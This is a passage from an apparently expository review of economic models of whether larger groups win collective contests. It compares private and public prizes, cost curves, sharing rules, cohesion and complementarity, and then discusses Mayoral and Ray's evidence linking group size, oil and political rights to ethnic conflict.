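Suppose a group campaigns for a right worth 10 to each member and a grant of 90 that the members will split. In Esteban and Ray's terms, P = M = 100 and λ = 0.1, so the perceived publicness θ for a member of a group of N is N/(N + 9). If α is 0.5, growth is sure to help once θ reaches 0.5. This happens at nine members, when each would get 10 from the right and 10 from the grant.

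In a group of fewer than nine, adding a member lowers the group's chance of winning, because dividing the cash further reduces the existing members' effort by more than the new member contributes. A group is weakest at nine members, when it would win only 42% of the time against one person acting alone. A group of 81 would win half the time against that person, and a group of a thousand would win 68% of the time.

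The threshold depends on how much cash is at stake relative to the right. In general, growth is sure to help from

N = [(1 − α)/α] × [(1 − λ)M / λP]

members upwards. If the grant were 900 instead of 90, the threshold would be 90 members. If it stayed at 90 but α were only 0.1, the threshold would be 81. Neither is a large number for a political movement, so on Esteban and Ray's assumptions most large groups would gain from growing unless their prize were almost purely private or their costs almost linear.

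Esteban and Ray present the general result as a diagram with α on the horizontal axis and λ on the vertical axis. A boundary runs from the top left corner, where costs are linear and the prize is purely public, down to α = 1 on the horizontal axis. Above the boundary, growth always raises a group's chance of winning, as long as every group has a minimum number of members. Below it, growth may help or hurt, depending on the group's starting size. If P = M and the smallest possible group is one person, the boundary is the straight line λ = 1 − α, so an α of 0.5 requires a λ of at least 0.5. If every group has at least a hundred members, a λ of 0.01 is enough for the same α.

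Esteban and Ray write in their comments on the diagram that only the bottom left corner, with linear costs and a purely private prize, guarantees Olson's result. But their formula guarantees it along both axes. Larger groups do worse if costs are linear, unless the prize is purely public, and also if the prize is purely private and α is below 1. Later in the paper, Esteban and Ray name these two cases as the exceptions to their argument.

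Whether a small undivided part is enough for a large group also depends on how the two parts combine. In Esteban and Ray's formula, the undivided part never shrinks, so it makes up nearly all of what a member receives once the group is large enough. In Cheikbossian and Fayat's formula, the prize per member shrinks by the same percentage each time the group grows by 1%. With a δ of 0.9 and an α of 0.5, the larger group is then less likely to win than its rival at every size, and its chance is 23% if it is a hundred times as large. Esteban and Ray's formula fits a movement that wants both a legal right and some money. Cheikbossian and Fayat's is closer to a park that becomes a little more crowded with every new visitor, and a larger group size doesn't necessarily make a prize of that kind more public.

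### Winning more often, gaining less

When a prize is divided, members of a larger group can be worse off even if their group is more likely to win, because each receives a smaller share. Esteban and Ray's Proposition 3 compares the expected payoffs of members of different groups in the same equilibrium. Payoffs rise with group size when the prize is purely public and fall with group size when it is purely private, however fast marginal costs rise.

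In the contest over 1,000 in cash with α = 2, the group of a thousand wins 82% of the time and the group of ten wins 18%. After the cost of effort, however, each member of the large group expects only 0.82, while each member of the small group expects 17.2. If the prize were instead worth 100 to every member of the winning group, a member of the large group would expect 95.6 and a member of the small group about 4.3.

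Members of a large group save only a little by putting in less effort. With a constant α, the cost of a member's effort is never more than 1/(N(1 + α)) of the prize she can expect, which is a thirtieth in a group of ten with an α of 2. No reduction in effort can make up for a cash share that is a hundred times smaller.

For mixed prizes, Esteban and Ray show that once a group is large enough, further growth raises its members' payoffs, because almost everything they receive is then undivided. They can still be worse off than the members of a small group. In the example of the right and the grant, each member of the group of a thousand would gain from further growth but expects only about 6.9, while her lone opponent, who would keep the whole grant, expects about 17.2. Esteban and Ray leave open how private a prize has to be before members do better in small groups.

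This affects whether large groups form. If people can choose their group and care only about their own payoff, they have reason to keep a group competing for cash small, even when a larger one would win more often. Esteban and Ray reply that people may also care about being on the successful side, as managers may care about a firm's size as well as its profits. They add that many groups consist of everyone who wants a certain outcome, so there is little room to choose who belongs.

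### Dividing an opponent

Esteban and Ray cite the maxim "divide and conquer" as one observation against Olson. If small groups were more effective, they argue, a ruler who split an opponent into several parts would face stronger opposition. But their own model explains the maxim no better than Olson's account does. Members of a smaller group in the model always put in more effort per head than members of a larger one, so people work harder after a split.

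With quadratic costs and a public prize, a ruling group of 100 and a united opposition of 100 each have a 50% chance of winning. If the opposition splits into two groups of 50, each with its own aims, each half has a 28% chance and the ruler's chance falls to 44%. Each half is less likely to win than the united opposition was, as Proposition 1 implies, but their combined chance is higher, at 56%. The ruler also loses from the split with other combinations of α and λ. As in the argument for Proposition 2, the extra effort from the split raises total effort, which lowers the chance of every group that didn't split.

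So a larger group can be stronger than a smaller one but no stronger than its own parts would be if they fought separately. Making sense of the maxim requires adding something the model leaves out, such as factions that fight each other instead of the ruler.

### When effort costs rise, and when they don't

The argument requires marginal costs to rise with effort. Esteban and Ray think this is normal, since people's time and ability to borrow are limited.

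Both reasons apply most strongly to poor people, who find it harder to borrow and are more likely to give time than money. Esteban and Ray infer that battles over job training or welfare will involve large groups, while battles over tax cuts or tariffs, where rich participants can pay instead of working, will involve small and narrow ones. They present this as an application of their theory and do not test it on data.

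Esteban and Ray's example of the rich shows how money can undermine their result. When campaigners can hire lobbyists, canvassers or soldiers at a constant price, nobody has to bear a marginal cost above that price. This helps a small group most, because its members are the ones who would otherwise put in enough effort to push their marginal cost above the price.

A second difficulty is that each member of a large group contributes very little, and the marginal cost of small contributions may be almost constant. In the earlier example, where the burden of giving up another unit of money is inversely proportional to what a person has left, α equals the amount given divided by the amount left. It is 1 for someone who gives half of her money and about 0.01 for someone who gives a hundredth. Esteban and Ray avoid this difficulty by assuming that marginal cost starts at zero. If the first dollar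 or hour has a real cost, α falls towards zero as contributions shrink, and their condition fails for the large groups it was supposed to favour.

The table shows how much this can matter in the contest between ten people and a thousand. The first row is the quadratic case. In the second row, members can also hire help at 0.5 per unit. In the third, every unit of effort costs 1 more than in the first. The private prize is 1,000 in cash, and the public prize is worth 100 to each member of the winning group.

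| Marginal cost of effort | Large group's chance, private prize | Large group's chance, public prize |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 50% | 91% |
| a, but never more than 0.5 | 26% | 80% |
| 1 + a | 1% | 67% |

In the third row, the private prize gives almost the same result as linear costs. A member of the large group has at most 1 to gain and gives up at least 1 for each unit of effort, so she contributes almost nothing. A more valuable prize would weaken this effect, because each member would put in more effort and reach the range where her costs climb.

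Esteban and Ray's result for public prizes is more robust than their more surprising result for cash, because it depends much less on the shape of the cost curve. With a public prize, the large group keeps an advantage in all three rows, though the advantage shrinks when effort has a low cost or is costly to start. To win cash more often than a small rival, a large group needs members whose costs rise steeply even when each does very little.

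### The other assumptions

In *Collective action*, a review written fifty years after Olson's book, Sandler (2015) says Olson's claims depend mainly on how rival the benefit is, how individual contributions combine, what people assume about one another's behaviour, and whether taking part has a cost. Esteban and Ray vary the first, hold the other three fixed, and add the shape of the cost curve as another consideration.

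Esteban and Ray also assume that the members of a group are identical. In Baik's contests with linear costs, only the member who valued victory most made any effort, whereas rising costs spread the effort across members. Because members of the same group face the same odds, the condition for each member's choice implies that the ratio of two members' efforts is the ratio of what they stand to gain, raised to the power 1/α. If one member values victory twice as much as another, she makes twice the effort when α is 1 and four times the effort when α is 0.5. When α is 0.1, she makes about a thousand times the effort, which is close to Baik's result. A group can therefore gain very little from growing much larger if its costs are nearly linear and the newcomers value victory less than existing members do.

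Esteban and Ray also assume that people don't care which rival wins if their own group loses. In an election, a left-wing party might have a 30% chance of winning, a centre party 40% and a right-wing party 30%. If a centre victory is worth nothing to the left's supporters, another unit of their effort is worth 0.7w/A to each of them. If it is worth half as much as their own victory, the unit is worth only 0.5w/A, because some of the left's added chance of winning comes from the centre. Growth in the centre party would then help it further, because the left's supporters would have more reason to rely on the centre's effort instead of their own.

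*Public good provision with participation costs* (Conlon and Pecorino 2022) shows that a small fixed cost of taking part will stop a large enough group from providing a good that is only slightly rival, if the benefit each person gets from a given total of contributions shrinks to zero as the group grows. Pecorino and Temimi had added such costs to this framework earlier and concluded that a large group would still provide the good. A member may be very well off whether or not she contributes, but the gain from her own contribution goes to zero and eventually no longer covers the cost of taking part. The benefit shrinks to zero in this way when the prize is worth Y/Nᵟ to each member, for any δ above zero. It does not with Esteban and Ray's mixed prize, because the undivided part keeps its value however many people share in the victory.

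As Nitzan and Ueda point out, members in the model share the private part of the prize equally, so someone who worked all year gets as much cash as someone who stayed at home. A group that could pay members for what they did would give them another reason to work. In the model, a group's effort is also the sum of its members' efforts, so ten hours from one person count as much as one hour from each of ten people. That is clearly wrong for a petition or a mass demonstration. Cheikbossian and Fayat show that if efforts complement one another strongly enough, a large group can win more often even with linear costs and a purely private prize, the case in which it otherwise does worst.

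## The view that organisation and the way efforts combine decide the outcome

Other economists have varied how a group shares its prize, who decides how much each member does, and how members' efforts combine. They find that these changes can greatly affect a large group's prospects, even if the prize and the cost curve stay the same. They think size helps most when a group can get its members to work for one another, or when many people can do its task better than a few.

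### A group that acts as one

Suppose a leader sets every member's effort to make the group's total payoff as large as possible, as the leaders in Mayoral and Ray's model do. The leader counts what all N members gain from a further unit of effort, so the condition for each member's effort becomes

(1/A)(1 − pᵢ)Nᵢwᵢ = v′(aᵢ).

The only change from the basic model is the extra Nᵢ on the left. With two such groups and a constant cost elasticity α, the odds are given by

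(p₁/p₂)¹⁺ᵅ = (w₁/w₂)(N₁/N₂)¹⁺ᵅ.

For a public prize, members of both groups work equally hard, so a group's odds of winning equal the ratio of its size to its rival's, whatever the cost curve. A group a hundred times as large as its rival wins 99% of the time. For a private prize, the odds are that ratio raised to the power α/(1 + α). The table compares these exponents, 1 and α/(1 + α), with those for members who decide for themselves how hard to work.

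| Prize | Members decide for themselves | Each group acts as one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private | (α − 1)/(1 + α) | α/(1 + α) |
| Public | α/(1 + α) | 1 |

Making a private prize public adds 1/(1 + α) to the exponent, and so does ending free riding, because each multiplies the gain that motivates a member's effort by N. A public prize gives her N times as much as an equal split would, while a group that acts as one sets her effort according to the gains of all N members instead of hers alone. United groups competing for cash therefore have the same odds as groups of free riders competing for a public prize.

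Ending free riding in both groups can leave people worse off overall, because much of the extra effort cancels out. In the contest between ten people and a thousand over 1,000 in cash, with quadratic costs, total effort rises from 32 units to 316 if each group acts as one, and the large group's chance of winning rises from 50% to 91%. The expected payoff rises from 0.50 to 0.87 for each member of the large group, but falls from 48.8 to 5.0 for each member of the small group. The total for all 1,010 people falls from 987 to 917.

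This benchmark assumes that members obey, but doesn't explain why they would, even though each would do better by slacking while the others worked.

### Paying members for what they do

Nitzan and Ueda show how a group can get the same effort from members who each decide how hard to work. Before the contest, each group adopts a rule for sharing any cash it wins. The group divides a fraction f of the cash in proportion to members' efforts and the rest equally. If f is 1, someone who does a tenth of the group's work gets a tenth of the cash. Members know their own group's rule but not the rules of other groups. Nitzan and Ueda think this is realistic because a group could announce one rule and secretly adopt another.

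A group that cared only about winning would set f at 1. But its members would then be working partly to take cash from one another, and Nitzan and Ueda, citing Amartya Sen's 1966 analysis of cooperatives, point out that this can make people work harder than is good for the group. They assume that the group chooses the rule with the highest payoff per member. For Esteban and Ray's mixed prize, their formula gives

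f = (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − θᵢ),

where θ is again the undivided part as a share of what one member receives. As long as f comes out below 1, members make exactly the effort that a leader would have set.

For a purely private prize, θ is 0 and f equals the group's chance of losing. In the example with quadratic costs, the group of a thousand divides 9% of the cash according to effort, while the group of ten divides 91% that way. A group that is likely to win anyway gains little from further effort, so it has less need to reward effort and can share the prize more equally. For the same reason, Nitzan and Ueda find that richer groups and groups with lower effort costs share more equally than their rivals.

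On group size, they find that the larger group is always more likely to win unless the prize is purely private. Even a purely private prize favours the larger group if α stays above some positive level, which matches the exponent α/(1 + α). Esteban and Ray needed α to exceed 1 for that result. With a sharing rule, a prize of which even a small part is undivided favours the larger group under any cost curve that Nitzan and Ueda allow. (They exclude linear costs.)

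The rule can end free riding only if there is enough cash. The formula gives a fraction below 1 only when the group's chance of winning is greater than θ. Suppose two groups of a thousand compete for the prize with a λ of 0.1 from the first table. Each wins half the time, but the undivided part makes up 92% of what a member receives. To end free riding, each group would need about six times as much cash as the prize contains. Even if a group paid out all the cash by effort, its members would still do too little. Nitzan and Ueda prove their result on group size for contests in which every group can choose a fraction between 0 and 1. With Esteban and Ray's kind of prize, the larger group keeps its advantage even when some group cannot, because the total reward for effort does not shrink as the group grows.

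A purely public prize cannot be divided among a group's members, so a sharing rule is useless for the kind of prize that most favours large groups. Such a group could instead share the burden of effort, for instance by compensating members who do more. *Cost Sharing in Collective Contests* (Nitzan and Ueda, 2014) examines such arrangements.

Rules for sharing the prize also require a lot of enforcement. The group has to measure what each member did, and it has to honour the rule after victory, when it no longer needs anyone's effort. Nitzan and Ueda assume it can do both. They suggest that larger groups may well do worse if members cannot commit to any rule and each member of the winning group takes what they can.

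Nitzan and Ueda had studied a version of that case in *Collective contests for commons and club goods* (2009), where the winners use the prize as a commons, like a fishing ground open to all of them. Members free ride before the victory and overuse the prize after it. Nitzan and Ueda find conditions under which these problems make a larger group less successful, and others under which it is more successful despite them. They also consider what happens if the winning group can partly restrict its members' access.

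Overuse can sharply reduce the value of a shared prize, as in a textbook fishery. If the return per hour of fishing falls in a straight line as total fishing rises, and each of N winners fishes for herself, each earns a profit proportional to 1/(N + 1)². Doubling N then cuts profit per head to about a quarter, rather than to half as it would if the winners split a fixed sum. With quadratic costs of effort, a group of a thousand would have a 10% chance of beating a group of ten, compared with 50% for a fixed sum.

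### Cohesion

Most groups fall somewhere between a crowd of free riders and a single body. Esteban and Ray, in *Linking Conflict to Inequality and Polarization*, a paper published in 2011, describe this range with one number, which they call cohesion. It is the weight, κ, that a member gives to each fellow member's payoff when she decides how much to do. If κ is 0, she counts only her own payoff. If κ is 1, she counts everyone's payoff equally, and the group acts as one. (Esteban and Ray write it as α, which has another meaning here.) A member of a group of N therefore acts as if a victory were worth

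1 + κ(N − 1)

times what she herself receives.

Esteban and Ray interpret κ either as altruism or as a summary of how far monitoring, promises and threats overcome free riding. On the second interpretation, κ reflects a group leader's bargaining power over individual members. Monitoring could include punishing free riders, which some laboratory experiments allow. The model doesn't explain where the cohesion comes from or what is needed to maintain it. This is a serious omission, because members can also leave the monitoring to others.

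Even a little cohesion can make members of a very large group act as if victory were worth far more than their own gain. With a κ of 0.01, a member acts as if victory were worth 1.09 times her own gain in a group of ten, 11 times in a group of a thousand, and 10,000 times in a group of a million. If two groups have the same κ and both are large enough, the odds between them are almost the same as if each group acted as a single player.

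That conclusion depends on cohesion staying the same as a group grows. If each member cares about the gains of twenty friends as much as her own, and about no one else's, she acts as if victory were worth 21 times her own gain, whether the group has a thousand members or a million. Cohesion of this kind makes both groups work harder without changing either group's chance of winning.

Small groups may also find it easier to organise. The next table shows what happens when only one side organises, again for a group of a thousand against a group of ten with quadratic costs.

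| Which group acts as one | Large group's chance, private prize | Large group's chance, public prize |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 50% | 91% |
| Only the small group | 24% | 76% |
| Only the large group | 97% | 99.7% |
| Both | 91% | 99% |

For a private prize, the large group's chance of winning ranges from 24% to 97%, depending on which groups are organised. The range is narrower for a public prize, but only because each extra unit of effort is harder than the last. If every unit were equally hard, a united group of ten would beat a thousand free riders 91% of the time even for a public prize.

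### Returns to scale and the value of numbers

In *Technological Determinants of the Group-Size Paradox*, Kolmar and Rommeswinkel (2011) focus on what group members' efforts achieve rather than on members' motives. They ask whether 10,000 people demonstrating for ten hours have the same influence as 100,000 demonstrating for one hour. Both crowds demonstrate for 100,000 hours in total, but the larger one may attract more media attention and worry politicians more.

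A contest has a positive group-size bias if the same total effort achieves more when more people supply it, and a negative bias if it achieves less. Returns to scale are separate, and describe what happens when the same people all do more. They are decreasing if, for example, everyone in the crowd of 10,000 stays for twenty hours instead of ten and the demonstration's influence less than doubles.

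Kolmar and Rommeswinkel assume a public prize, linear costs and, at first, members who value victory equally. They show that an additional member never raises the group's chance of winning if there is no group-size bias and returns to scale are constant or decreasing. With constant returns, a new member never lowers the group's chance if the bias is positive and never raises it if the bias is negative.

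They illustrate this with a formula in which a group of N members who supply X units of effort in total has an impact of

Nᵇ × Xʳ.

The exponent b is the group-size bias, and r measures returns to scale. When two groups compete for a public prize, both supply the same total effort in equilibrium, as in the basic model with linear costs. The larger group's odds of winning are therefore the ratio of its size to the smaller group's, raised to the power b. If the demonstration of 100,000 has twice the influence of the one of 10,000 for the same number of hours, the larger group wins two-thirds of the time.

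This approach also explains the effect of rising effort costs in Esteban and Ray's model. Suppose that a units of effort cost a member a², and that her contribution is the cost she bears. One member who bears a cost of 100 supplies 10 units of effort, while a hundred members who each bear a cost of 1 supply 100 units in total. Spreading the same total cost over a hundred people therefore produces ten times as much effort. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel show that rising costs are always equivalent to linear costs combined with decreasing returns and a positive group-size bias. In the formula, r is 1/(1 + α) and b is α/(1 + α), the exponent for a public prize in Esteban and Ray's model.

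Kolmar and Rommeswinkel conclude that convex costs are only one of several possible reasons why a group's size might help it. A demonstration, for example, may benefit from its size even if nobody finds the tenth hour harder than the first. The paper mistakenly gives quadratic costs as the turning point above which large groups win more often. That is the turning point for a purely private prize, whereas for the public prize the paper analyses, any rise in marginal cost is enough.

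They also suggest that decreasing returns can cancel out a positive bias, because members then gain too little from extra effort to overcome free riding. This doesn't happen in their own formula. Returns to scale drop out of the odds for a public prize. For a private prize, the odds are the size ratio raised to the power b − r, so stronger returns hurt the larger group. The smaller group supplies more total effort when the winners divide the prize, and a higher r increases the effect of that difference.

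These results need no enforcement, since every member still does only what suits her. A large group with a positive bias can win even if its members are unorganised and each does very little. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel find a parallel among ostriches. One study found that each ostrich in a larger group spends less of its time with its head up to look for predators, but at least one bird has its head up for more of the time.

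Their evidence on human groups is mixed. They cite a study of file-sharing communities in which members of larger communities were less likely to cooperate, but the larger communities still provided more in total. They also cite research suggesting that small groups agree on goals more easily and lobby with a more consistent message. Being larger could therefore be a disadvantage in work like lobbying.

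### When efforts complement one another

One lawyer working for a year can't replace a legal team that includes a researcher and a courtroom advocate. Cheikbossian and Fayat build this complementarity into a contest between two groups. They raise each member's effort to a power ρ between 0 and 1, add up the results, and raise the total to the power 1/ρ. If ρ is 1, this is the ordinary sum. If ρ is one half, ten people working one hour each produce a combined effort of 100, while one person working ten hours produces 10.

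With their measure of rivalry δ, which is 0 for a public prize and 1 for a private one, the odds are the size ratio raised to the power

1/ρ − (1 + δ)/(1 + α).

If costs are linear, any complementarity favours the larger group when the prize is public, but when the prize is private, the larger group is favoured only if ρ is below one half. The table shows the chance that a group of a thousand beats a group of ten when costs are linear and the prize is private.

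| ρ | Large group's chance, private prize and linear costs |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% |
| 0.8 | 3% |
| 1/2 | 50% |
| 1/3 | 99% |

Cheikbossian and Fayat also find that members of the larger group can be better off than members of the smaller one when ρ is at most one third, even though they have to divide the prize. That cannot happen in Esteban and Ray's model.

The advantage comes from a bonus for numbers in Cheikbossian and Fayat's formula, not from complementarity itself. Under that formula, ten people working an hour each achieve more as ρ falls, so the bonus grows. In Kolmar and Rommeswinkel's terms, this is a group-size bias of 1/ρ − 1. They use a similar formula without the bonus, so that ten people working an hour each always achieve 10, and find that complementarity then makes no difference to the odds when the members of a group are alike.

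So it matters which formula better describes a given task. Cheikbossian and Fayat give the example of the 2016 protests in South Korea against President Park Geun-hye. The strength of the protests lay in how many people came to the same place at the same time. A bonus for numbers seems right for these protests but wrong for a legal team, which needs a few different skills and gains little from a hundredth lawyer. In the extreme cases, only the lowest effort in the group counts (a weakest-link contest) or only the highest (a best-shot contest), and neither rewards numbers as such.

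Complementarity matters when members value victory differently. Suppose one member of a group values it at 100 and the other at 25. If their efforts are perfect substitutes, a newcomer has to value victory at more than 100 to improve the group's chances, as in Baik's result. In Kolmar and Rommeswinkel's formula, the threshold falls to 62.5 with moderate complementarity and approaches 40 as it becomes impossible for one person's effort to replace another's. In that formula, a newcomer below the threshold weakens the group, because the formula measures members' efforts relative to the size of the group. This fits a team that needs everyone's help better than a campaign that can ignore its inactive supporters.

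### When members don't know one another's costs

In all of these models, members know what participation costs everyone else. In Battaglini and Palfrey's *Organizing for Collective Action* (2024), each member knows only her own cost, which is between 0 and 1. The group has no rival and succeeds if at least m of its n members take part. Success is worth v to every member, including those who did nothing. Since v is less than 1, some members would refuse to take part even if success depended on them.

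What matters for large groups is how fast m rises with n. Battaglini and Palfrey show that if m grows more slowly than n to the power 2/3, an unorganised group can become almost certain to succeed as it grows. If m grows faster than that, there is a size beyond which nobody takes part at all. The power 2/3 comes from comparing how many people are willing to act with how many the group needs:

- A member takes part only if her cost is below v times the chance that her participation decides the outcome.
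- That chance is at most roughly 1/√m, because the number of other participants varies from one case to another and is unlikely to be exactly m − 1.
- If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of members willing to act is therefore at most about v/√m, while the group needs a share of m/n.
- The willing share can keep up with the required share only if m/n shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m, which means that m grows no faster than n to the power 2/3.

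Battaglini and Palfrey's result is more favourable to large groups than Nöldeke and Peña's, in which a fixed number of contributors became harder to find as the group grew. Nöldeke and Peña assumed that every member had the same cost of taking part, whereas in Battaglini and Palfrey's model some members have a cost close to zero, and a large group has more of them. If nobody's cost were close to zero, this advantage would disappear.

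An organisation can help without paying or forcing anyone. In what Battaglini and Palfrey call a volunteer-based organisation, members say whether they are willing to act. The project needs m members to succeed. If fewer than m volunteer, the organisation calls off the project and nobody bears any cost. Otherwise, it picks exactly m volunteers at random. Each of them has good reason to act, because they know the project will fail if they don't. Members may still free ride by not volunteering.

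In one of Battaglini and Palfrey's examples, v is 0.8 and m is 0.2 times n to the power 0.85, so a group of 200 needs about 18 participants and a group of 10,000 needs about 500. Without an organisation, every group of 200 or more is certain to fail. With a volunteer-based organisation, even groups of more than 10,000 succeed over 20% of the time. But the chance of success still falls towards zero as the group grows further, and they prove that no organisation without payments or coercion can prevent this when m grows faster than n to the power 2/3.

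A strong organisation, which can hold members to a decision they would rather abandon, does much better. Battaglini and Palfrey describe a community of ten that needs three people to run an event worth 0.5 to everyone. If it draws three names at random, each member has a 30% chance of having to help. Even a member whose cost of helping is 1 would accept the draw in advance, since she expects to lose 0.3 and gain 0.5, but she would rather refuse once picked. If the organisation can compel her, the event is certain to go ahead. The same method works in a group of any size, as long as the fraction of members needed (m/n) is below the event's value to each member (v). Battaglini and Palfrey conclude that societies of tens of millions may need a government with powers of coercion to solve such problems.

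How these findings apply to a contest depends on what determines m, the number of people needed. If a rival's strength fixes m, it doesn't rise with the group's size, n, and a larger group is more likely to succeed. If m rises with n, as when a general strike needs a tenth of the workforce, a very large group will fail unless it can compel people to take part.

### When members can wait and see

Real campaigns take time, and people can watch how many others have joined before they decide. In the model in *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024), members decide in each period whether to join. Joining is irreversible, everyone can see how many have joined, and the benefit arrives as soon as m members have joined.

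If one participant is enough, the group succeeds eventually as long as someone's cost is below v, and a larger group succeeds sooner. Battaglini and Palfrey returned to this problem in 2025, in *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*. If the group needs more than one participant, the campaign can stall permanently. When few people join, the remaining members can't tell whether the others who haven't joined are waiting for someone else to act or find the cost too high. They may become so pessimistic that nobody else joins, even though enough members would have been willing.

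In very large groups, the campaign succeeds almost at once or not at all. Success is possible if the required share of members, m/n, falls faster than the cube root of 1/n, which is equivalent to the earlier condition. If the share falls more slowly, or stays fixed at even a tiny percentage, the group fails. Battaglini and Palfrey call this the "Curse of Large Numbers". They prove it by showing that an organisation could reproduce the payoffs of any equilibrium of the campaign by collecting reports from members and making recommendations. Since such an organisation can't make these very large groups succeed without coercion, giving members more time can't either.

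## Evidence from civil conflicts: does the kind of prize change which groups fight?

Civil wars offer a way to test these models, because ethnic groups of very different sizes have fought governments over both kinds of prize. Oil, a private prize, was central to the Ijaw conflict in Nigeria, while the conflict in Burundi was over political control, a public prize. Mayoral and Ray compared ethnic groups in 145 countries and found that size alone poorly predicts how often a group fights. But smaller groups fight more when their homelands are rich in oil, and larger groups fight more in countries that deny people political and civil rights.

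### Why a group might fight when it will probably lose

The model has two sides, a potential rebel group and the rest of society. The group can accept an equal division of the prize or fight for all of it. If it fights, each side has a leader and acts as one. The group fights if its members expect to gain more from conflict, after accounting for their effort, than from peace.

Let n be the group's share of the population and p its chance of winning. In equilibrium, a member can expect to keep a fraction

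p − p(1 − p)/(1 + α)

of what victory would bring her. The part after the minus sign is the cost of her effort, and α is the cost elasticity.

Suppose the prize is oil and costs are quadratic. A group with 10% of the population has a 25% chance of winning. After the cost of effort, fighting is worth 15.6% of the oil to the group as a whole, whereas an equal division would give it 10%. It therefore fights, even though it will probably lose. A group with 40% of the population has a 45% chance of winning, but fighting is worth only 33% of the oil to it, less than the 40% it would get from an equal division. Groups with less than a quarter of the population fight and larger ones don't. With other cost elasticities, the threshold stays between about 25% and 27%.

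Mayoral and Ray's example of a public prize is religious programming on national television, which a religious group wants in an otherwise secular society. In peace, the two sides get equal airtime. If they fight, the group's chance of winning equals its share of the population. With quadratic costs, the group fights only if it makes up more than about 62% of the population. Above about 71%, it fights whatever the cost curve.

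The table shows both cases with quadratic costs, as percentages of the full prize. The oil figures are for the whole group, and the airtime figures are for each member.

| Group's share of population | Oil: value of fighting | Oil: value of peace | Airtime: value of fighting | Airtime: value of peace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 16% | 10% | 6% | 50% |
| 20% | 22% | 20% | 12% | 50% |
| 40% | 33% | 40% | 28% | 50% |
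| 70% | 48% | 70% | 60% | 50% |

The result for public prizes depends heavily on how the prize is divided in peacetime. A group with 70% of the population fights because it gets only half the airtime. If airtime were divided in proportion to population, the group would get 70% without fighting, and no group of any size would gain from conflict. The model already divides oil this way, because every person gets an equal share. So the model changes the peacetime rule along with the kind of prize, and large groups fight over public prizes only where they get less than a proportional share in peacetime.

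Because fighting is wasteful, society could always offer a single rebel group enough to keep the peace. Mayoral and Ray point out that this may be impossible when many groups could rebel. In the oil example, if ten groups each had a tenth of the population, each would need 15.6% of the oil to stay peaceful, which adds up to 156%.

### Comparing 1,475 groups

Mayoral and Ray take their ethnic groups from a dataset based on a Soviet atlas of the 1960s. They count a group once for each country it lives in, which gives 1,475 group-country pairs. They count a group as in conflict in any year from 1960 to 2006 in which it fought the state and more than 25 people died in battle. Groups were in conflict in about 4% of the yearly observations.

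The private prize is oil in a group's homeland, which they measure by multiplying the area of the oil fields by the world oil price and taking the logarithm. For the public prize, they use Freedom House's ratings of political and civil rights. They reason that the fewer rights people have, the more there is to win, both for a group that wants democracy and for one that wants to rule by force. They use each country's average rating for 1972–75 and look only at later conflicts, because a war can itself lead a government to restrict rights.

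The main estimates compare groups within the same country and year and control for other differences between groups, such as whether a group was in power, how mountainous its homeland is and whether it was fighting the year before.

Group size alone has no significant relationship with the share of years a group spends in conflict (p = 0.555, meaning that chance alone would produce a relationship at least this strong more than half the time). When Mayoral and Ray let the effect of size vary with the prize, the effect becomes more negative as oil increases (p = 0.022) and more positive as rights become scarcer (p = 0.036). When both prizes are small, or both are large, size makes no significant difference.

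The theory requires the effect of group size to reverse, not just weaken, when there is a lot of oil. To check this, Mayoral and Ray divided the groups with oil into quarters by how much they have. Smaller groups fight more in the quarter with the most oil (p = 0.006) and probably in the next quarter (p = 0.070). Among groups with no oil, larger ones fight more.

The estimated effects look small for a single year. Mayoral and Ray calculate the effect of increasing a group's size by one standard deviation, or 23% of the country's population. This raises the probability of conflict by 5.5% for a group without oil in a country with the worst rights rating, and lowers it by about 4% for a group with a lot of oil in a country with the best rating. Their coefficients imply that these are percentages of the average risk, so each is a change of about 0.2 percentage points a year.

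But conflicts tend to last. In the same estimates, a group that fought last year is about 90 percentage points more likely to fight this year than a similar group that didn't. A lasting difference in yearly risk therefore grows to about ten times its initial size. The full difference would be roughly two percentage points, which is substantial when the average risk is 4%.

### How robust the pattern is

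The pattern for private prizes also appears when Mayoral and Ray replace oil with minerals or with the homeland's share of the country's land. The most convincing check follows the same groups over time, as new discoveries and changes in the world price alter the value of their oil. The link between oil and fighting by smaller groups remains even though this comparison removes fixed differences between groups, such as a long history of grievance.

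The evidence on public prizes is less secure. Three alternative measures (autocracy, exclusion from power and child mortality) give the expected result when tested without a private prize. But child mortality is no longer significant when the estimates include oil (p = 0.14), and lack of rights is not significant when land is the private prize (p = 0.26). The rights rating also can't be tested by following groups over time, because it is a single figure for each country.

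Both results depend partly on East and Central Africa, which has 15% of the observations but 30% of those in which a group was fighting. Without that region, neither result is significant when Mayoral and Ray estimate them together. They point out that dropping so many conflicts was bound to make the estimates less precise. That's fair, but it also means the evidence from the rest of the world is fairly weak.

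The public-prize estimates also don't directly test the 62% threshold. A country can have only one group that large, so at most 145 of the 1,475 pairs could pass it, and the average group has about 10% of its country's population. The estimates show that larger groups tend to fight more where rights are scarce, but the model predicts peace for most of the groups compared because they are so small.

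### Are oil and lack of rights measuring prizes?

Oil can fund a war as well as motivate it. A small group might need oil money to buy weapons, while a large group could find other funds. Mayoral and Ray argue that such funding would only help small groups catch up with large ones. It wouldn't explain why, among groups with plenty of oil, small ones fight more than large ones.

They also find that larger groups fight more when they hold oil per head constant. This fits their theory, in which a large group holds back because each member would get so little. But oil per head is also the amount available to arm each member, so this check can't fully separate oil's effect as a prize from its effect as a means of winning.

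Lack of rights is harder to interpret because a government that denies people rights may also crush small rebellions quickly, leaving only large groups able to sustain a war. Larger groups would then fight more under repressive governments even if the prize were the same everywhere. Mayoral and Ray do test a different explanation, that majorities rise up against the small elites that run many autocracies. The pattern remains when they leave out autocracies with unusually small ruling groups.

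The rating also combines two kinds of public prize. If a group wins democratic rights for the whole country, other groups benefit too and may leave that group to do the fighting. If it seizes power for itself, other groups may lose heavily and so have reason to resist. Mayoral and Ray treat both as public prizes, which is enough for their model of two sides, but the data don't show whether large groups fight as readily for one kind as for the other.

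Many conflicts also involve both public and private prizes. Mayoral and Ray note that looting and land grabs accompanied the ethnic violence in Rwanda, and that Sudan's second civil war was about religion and culture as well as oil. So they look at how the effect of group size changes with each kind of prize, rather than sorting wars into two types.

### From group size to a country's ethnic make-up

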